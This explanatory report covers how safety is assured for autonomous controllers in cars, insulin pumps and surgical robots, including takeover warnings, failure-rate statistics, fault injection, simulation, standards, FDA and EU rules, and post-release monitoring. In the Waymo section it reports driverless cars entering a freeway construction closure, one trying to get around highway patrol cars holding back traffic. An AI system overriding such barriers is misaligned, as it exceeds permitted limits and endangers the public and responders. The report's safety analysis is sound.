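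*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the field too often treats variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variation. The caregivers' corrections are a good example, since no alarm could have specified the right response each night. But people's ability to improvise does not justify giving them only two seconds to do it.

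Designers can give people a better chance. The simplest improvement is usually an earlier warning. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed time. They propose predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer:

$$\text{warning time} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

In the studies compared, the recommended warnings implied an average buffer of 6 seconds beyond the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A driver who is reading or tired should get more time. However, a warning given too early can seem like a false alarm, and the car can give an early warning only if its software predicts the problem.

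An alarm should also show what the machine has already done. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes* describes people who eat in response to a low-glucose warning even though the pump has already stopped their insulin, and end up with high glucose. This is another reason designers have to treat users' responses as part of the control problem. A message that insulin has stopped, with a new forecast, might help the wearer decide whether to eat, though the doctors' eye movements suggest that people may not read explanations.

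Practice addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them simulator training if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so training should also teach general problem-solving. For drivers, Schnebelen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which earlier takeover training improved performance. Another study they cite found that practice made drivers respond faster but did not improve where they looked, so evaluations of training have to measure more than response speed.

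### Handing over only when the person would do better

A common design hands control to a person whenever the machine is uncertain. This can make matters worse if the person is more likely to fail than the machine. *Learning to defer* instead trains a system on how both the machine and the person perform, to predict which should handle a given case.

Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the machine makes a serious error in situation *x*, and let *h*(*x*, *t*) be the probability that a person with *t* seconds of warning does. If a handover also carries a small added risk *c*, the system should hand over when

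$$m(x) > h(x,t) + c$$

Suppose a car's software has a 30% chance of causing a collision, a driver with eight seconds' warning has a 44% chance, as in the simulator, and *c* is 2%. The car should keep control and use its best fallback, such as braking. If 20 seconds of warning would reduce the driver's chance of a collision to 10%, the car should hand over. A rule based only on the machine's uncertainty would give the same result in both cases.

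The person's error rate, *h*, has to be measured in realistic conditions. Data from alert drivers at the wheel would underestimate *h* for someone who has been reading for ten minutes. There may be no data on either the person or the machine in a truly unfamiliar situation, so learning to defer does not remove epistemic uncertainty. If the system hands over only the hardest cases, the person gets no practice on easier ones, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

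### Real and nominal safeguards

To be a real safeguard, a person first needs enough time after a warning to notice it, understand the situation and act, and the action needs time to take effect. The Uber operator's 0.2 seconds and the half-second in the lane tests were both far too short. Bainbridge concludes that the response must be automatic for failures that develop within a few seconds without warning. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built.

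The person also needs information that doesn't depend on the machine's mistake. The intensive-care doctors had examined the patient, whereas a pump wearer who looks only at a faulty sensor's reading is relying on the same data the pump uses. A fingerstick test makes the wearer a much stronger safeguard, if something prompts them to do one. They also need a way to act on the result, such as sugar to treat an insulin overdose.

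Finally, an organisation has to check that the person is doing the job. Uber had the means to do this before the crash but seldom used them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed a camera that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian without help from the operator.

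## How can anyone show that unexpected failures are rare enough?

Uber's revised software avoided the pedestrian in a simulation of the crash, but by then its engineers knew what had gone wrong. Before people trust a controller on a road or in an operating room, they also need evidence about situations that have not yet caused harm. The simplest evidence is a long series of trials without a failure, but this proves less than most people would guess.

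### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works when *n* is large, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

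The SRT-H robot succeeded in all eight of its operations, so the exact formula gives an upper bound of 31% on its failure rate. (The 37% given earlier comes from a two-sided interval, which uses 2.5% in place of 5%.) The true rate may be far lower, but eight trials are too few to show it. A robot with a 10% failure rate would still complete eight operations in a row 43% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
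|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in 14 years, so a robot in wide use could complete 30,000 within months, far more than any animal study could include. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of US drivers.

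The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is easy to overlook. If 100 people each wear an insulin pump for 300 nights without a dangerous low, the formula treats this as 30,000 independent tests and gives a bound of one dangerous low in 10,000 nights. But suppose dangerous lows happen only to people with a lasting trait, such as an unusually slow response to insulin, and everyone with the trait would have had one during the trial. The trial then contains only 100 independent tests, one per person, and up to 3% of future wearers could have the trait.

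### Software updates and new patients

The bound applies to the system that was tested, under the conditions of the test. Strictly speaking, a software update creates a new system that has not been tested. Engineers usually reply that the change is small and the old record still counts. This is often reasonable, but the claim that failures are rare enough then depends heavily on that argument.

Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 runs, and the engineers are 99% sure that an update has not affected safety. If they are wrong, the new version fails once in 100 runs. The overall chance of failure on the next run is

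$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0002$$

The 1% chance that the new version has this flaw doubles the risk. A flaw that frequent would soon cause a failure in testing, so about 230 runs without one would cut the odds that it exists to a tenth of what they were. A short round of retesting is therefore likely to catch mistakes in an update that cause frequent failures, but not those that cause rare ones.

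A new mix of patients causes a similar problem. Imagine 30,000 clean operations, of which 300 involved unusual anatomy. The bound on the failure rate is about one in 10,000 for ordinary patients but one in 100 for unusual ones. If 10% of a new hospital's patients have unusual anatomy, the two bounds together allow a failure rate there of up to about one in 900. The SRT-H training data left out organs with unusual anatomy, so they provide no evidence about such cases.

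A controller can lose its skill as quickly as its safety when conditions change. The racing drone lost its skill on an altered track, and the National Academies mention similar results in car racing games.

### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers can save time by causing faults instead of waiting for them, a method called fault injection. They choose a variable, a type of error, a start time and a duration, then run the system and record whether harm follows. Zhou and colleagues did this with virtual patients, and Venugopalan and colleagues did it with a real pump.

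These tests measure how often a fault leads to a hazard. To get the overall hazard rate, engineers also need to know how often each fault occurs:

$$P(\text{hazard}) = \sum_i P(\text{fault}_i)\, P(\text{hazard}\mid \text{fault}_i)$$

In tests of KnowSafe, about 37% of injected faults led to unsafe glucose levels without a monitor, and about 2.7% did with KnowSafe. If a wearer's pump had one such fault every 1,000 nights, unsafe nights would fall from one in 2,700 to about one in 37,000. Showing a rate that low from observation alone would take more than 100,000 nights without an unsafe one.

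That is a large saving, but the answer is only as reliable as the assumed fault frequency and the list of faults. A fault missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, however common it is.

Injected faults can also be easier to detect than natural ones, as they were for Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor. An engineer who tested that monitor only on injected failures would have underestimated the share of failures it missed by a factor of about nine.

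### Making rare events common in a simulator

Ordinary variations can combine in unlikely ways to cause harm even when nothing is faulty. Running a simulator many times can find these combinations, but the number of runs needed soon becomes unmanageable. Suppose a pump gives a dangerous dose only when its sensor reads more than four standard deviations too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about once in 32,000 readings. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 3.2 million ordinary runs.

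Importance sampling makes the dangerous region common and then corrects for having done so. The engineers draw the errors *x* from an altered distribution *q* centred on the danger, and weight each harmful run by how likely its error is in the real distribution *f* compared with *q*:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{harm in run } i]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

About half of the runs now end in a dangerous dose, and about 450 runs give the same precision as 3.2 million.

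Another method, splitting, suits dangers that develop in stages. Engineers might save every simulated patient whose glucose falls below 100 mg/dL, restart many runs from those states, and save the ones that fall below 85, then 70, then 54. If a tenth of the runs pass each of the four stages, the probability of falling below 54 is one in 10,000, and a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate it.

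Both methods assume the simulator models the world accurately. If a manufacturing fault makes one reading in 1,000 four standard deviations too high, the dangerous event is about 30 times as common as the normal distribution implies. Importance sampling would still return one in 32,000, with the same small standard error.

Engineers can use a simulator to test all 8,000 combinations of instrument faults, surgeon's actions and patient conditions in the earlier example, and find one that nobody had thought about. But the simulator can't test a patient condition that its authors left out. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and a simulator built on the same assumption would have placed every pedestrian at a crosswalk. Engineers can add real incidents to the simulator afterwards, as Uber did, but this means they fill some gaps only after someone has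 been hurt.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses this limit. It covers harm caused by sensors or software that aren't good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, so that crash is the kind of event ISO 21448 is meant to prevent.

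ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples in the table do not come from the standard.

| Scenarios | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | A clear city street by day | Check that they remain safe |
| Known, hazardous | Low sun that hides a traffic light | Improve the design, or keep the car out of these conditions |
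| Unknown, hazardous | For Uber's designers, a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk | Search for them until there is good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unknown, not hazardous | An odd vehicle that the car happens to handle well | Record them when they turn up |

Developers search for unknown hazards by driving long distances, varying simulations and studying crashes. Nobody can count the hazards they have not found, but the rate at which new ones appear is a clue. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If *N* events include *N*₁ kinds that have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about

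$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 50 kinds have occurred only once, about one in 200 future unusual events will be of a new kind. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful the new event will be, and it holds only while the fleet keeps driving on the same sort of roads. It also depends on how finely people sort events into kinds.

Developers then have to combine tests, simulations and judgement into an assurance argument, a structured case that a system is safe enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, uses the terms of ISO 21448 to examine where such arguments are weak. Following earlier work, it distinguishes three kinds of confidence: in the context an argument assumes, in the evidence, and in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

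The 31% bound for the eight pig organs reflects only the strength of the evidence. Testing more organs of the same sort would not show whether organs without blood flow can stand in for patients, which is a question of context. The Fraunhofer paper concludes that when developers do not know which structures matter, reliable numbers are no longer possible and managing the uncertainty depends largely on qualitative judgement.

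The paper's view of simple cases is still fairly optimistic. It cites a convincing argument for one simple learned function, where properties of both the model and its environment could be established with high certainty. For more complex functions, such as detecting obstacles with a camera, it reports no industry agreement in 2023 on which methods are sufficient. It recommends combining numbers with qualitative argument and revising the whole case once the system is in use.

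### Waymo's record and the closed freeway

Waymo's driverless cars have far more exposure than any learned surgical robot or insulin controller. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article of November 2026, reported this figure and also that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

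These facts are consistent. The freeway incident was not an injury crash, so the 82% figure would not include it even if it had happened before June. One injury crash would not have changed the figure much either. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. They would have had 1,080 over the same distance, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have had about 194. One more crash would lower the 82% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

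An average over hundreds of millions of miles can thus be excellent even if the cars handle a rare situation badly. This is the problem Varshney and Alemzadeh found with average loss, on a much larger scale. The average also combines different kinds of roads, and a long record on city streets is only indirect evidence about freeways and even weaker evidence about a closed freeway.

Several cars entered the closure, which suggests that failures within a fleet may not be independent. Human drivers make different mistakes, but cars running the same software may all respond wrongly to the same situation, like the earlier fleet of devices that might share a design flaw. A thousand cars passing through a new kind of closure may then amount to little more than one test. The shared software also allows one correction to reach every car after a failure.

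Waymo made the comparison with human drivers itself. The result depends on which human crashes count as comparable and on how many minor injuries go unrecorded. Only large errors in these would reverse the conclusion. If Waymo had overestimated the human rate by a factor of two, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. Chance is also a minor concern with numbers this large. In the illustration above, allowing for random variation alone, the true reduction would be between about 79% and 85%.

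It is harder to show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, because deaths are so much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take almost exactly the distance the fleet has driven, 270 million miles, without a single death, so even a perfect record would barely be enough.

### What US regulators ask of closed-loop devices

Medical devices reach the market with much less exposure than this, so regulators must judge them mostly on design, testing and plans. FDA slides define autonomous medical devices as ones that perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". Their examples include insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery and surgical robots with autonomous assistance.

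The FDA's most relevant finished document is its 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop control devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* covered its release. In the guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider how patients vary, what happens when a sensor signal is wrong or missing, and whether users will become complacent. The guidance also addresses fallback modes and tests with simulated patients. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they usually need a good reason to depart from it.

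The fallback is the part that can help most in a condition nobody foresaw. A pump can return to a fixed rate when its readings stop making sense, without identifying the cause. However, a sensor that gives wrong but believable readings would not trigger the fallback.

The FDA issued draft guidance specifically for surgical robots on 24 September 2026. The first such robot in the US appeared in 1992, and the draft appears to be the first formal guidance on them from the agency's device centre, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) lists topics in the 50-page draft, including stability, delay, control of the instruments' movement, software, clinical data, labelling and training.

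The draft applies to robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. Medmarc reports that it excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of the advice may be relevant to them. A product that worked like SRT-H would therefore fall largely outside the draft's scope. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups raised questions about animal testing and simulation in their comments. Both matter a great deal for learned controllers, since animals are expensive and a simulator omits conditions its developers did not anticipate.

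The FDA is still collecting views on autonomous robots. It released a discussion paper on their benefits and risks on 6 November, according to a headline in the American Hospital Association notice *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors*. A public workshop followed on 2 and 3 December. According to the FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, its aim was to learn about users' experience and support the evaluation of benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology and key technical considerations, which suggests that the work is at an early stage.

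Meanwhile, ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years to develop autonomous surgical robots, including ones that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

### Changes planned in advance

An update weakens old evidence, so the FDA would normally review a significant change to a device. For software that uses AI, manufacturers can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects on benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. SAGES, a society of surgeons, describes the final guidance on such plans as part of the agency's response to devices that change over time.

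A plan of this kind works well for a foreseeable change, such as retraining a glucose forecaster each year on new records and releasing it only if it passes stated tests. It can also speed up repairing a newly discovered weakness, if the plan already included retraining on similar data. But it can't authorise a change that nobody anticipated, and its tests will cover the conditions known when the manufacturer wrote the plan.

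A model can also change without the device maker planning it. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published another discussion paper, on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper raises the problem of detecting changes in models supplied by other companies. A robot whose planner ran on such a model could behave differently after an update that the robot's manufacturer did not make and might not know about.

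Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA aims to finalise the surgical robot guidance in fiscal year 2027, along with a January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life. In the 2025 draft, the FDA encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor performance after release, which makes the draft more relevant to unknown conditions than most premarket tests.

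### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a device. Manufacturers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and robust. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle law.

The Act comes closest to addressing unknown conditions in its rules on risk management. A manufacturer has to analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" before release, and then evaluate other risks found by monitoring the system in use. Another provision covers systems that keep learning after release, whose biased outputs could influence their later inputs. An insulin controller that learned from the results of its doses could have this problem.

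Under the Act as passed, these duties were to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 August 2028. On either timetable, device makers did not yet have to meet them in December 2026. The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but neither set of rules is aimed at controllers of this kind.

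### What monitoring after release could detect

The US and EU approaches both rely largely on monitoring after release to deal with unknown conditions. In September 2025, the FDA asked for ways to "detect, assess and mitigate performance changes over time", according to AHA's *FDA seeks feedback on measuring AI-enabled medical device performance* (2025).

A project to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use has since begun. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said in November 2026 that ECRI has an FDA contract to help with this work. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals. He also said that ECRI had extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI and had started to receive reports.

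The reporting network could pick up events that nobody had defined in advance, but reports alone don't give a rate. By measuring performance across hospitals, the FDA project could supply the number of operations, which is missing from the TruDi reports.

The larger such a project is, the more reliably it would detect a rise in injuries. Suppose participating hospitals perform 100,000 operations a year with a robot that normally injures one patient in 10,000, so they expect ten injuries a year. If they investigate whenever they count 16 or more injuries in a year, they will have a false alarm about one year in 20. If an update doubled the injury rate, they would have an 84% chance of noticing within a year, by which time about ten extra patients would have been hurt. With only 10,000 operations a year, they would expect one injury. A threshold of four would keep false alarms rare, but they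 would have only a 14% chance of noticing a doubled rate within a year.

These figures assume that hospitals record every injury. If voluntary reports capture only a small share of events, as seems to happen with aborted operations in MAUDE, even the larger group might see too few to notice a doubling. Hospitals could get an earlier signal by counting more frequent events, such as surgeons' overrides, monitor alarms and switches to a fallback. They would have to check that these events rise and fall with injuries, because an update could reduce alarms just by making the monitor less sensitive.

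Monitoring discovers an unknown hazard only after people have met it, so the speed of release affects how many are hurt. After *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/*n*. If the next stage of the release adds another *n* uses, the expected number of failures at that rate is

$$n \times \frac{3}{n} = 3$$

If a manufacturer doubles the total number of uses at each stage, and continues only if no failures have occurred, the upper bound on expected failures in the next stage is about three at any scale. A manufacturer that jumps from 1,000 uses to a million could face about 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that later users resemble earlier ones, so a manufacturer would have to start again with small numbers for children or for a new type of operation.

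A hospital that notices a problem must also be able to stop using the device. Schabacker advised buyers to settle, before they introduce a tool, who can override it immediately and who decides whether to suspend it across a whole unit and when it is safe to use again. He also doubted the value of human review that nobody audits, since requiring a clinician to glance at an AI's reading of an X-ray does not show how often clinicians catch the AI's serious errors. Hospitals could measure that directly by applying fault injection to the clinicians, slipping known errors into their routine work.
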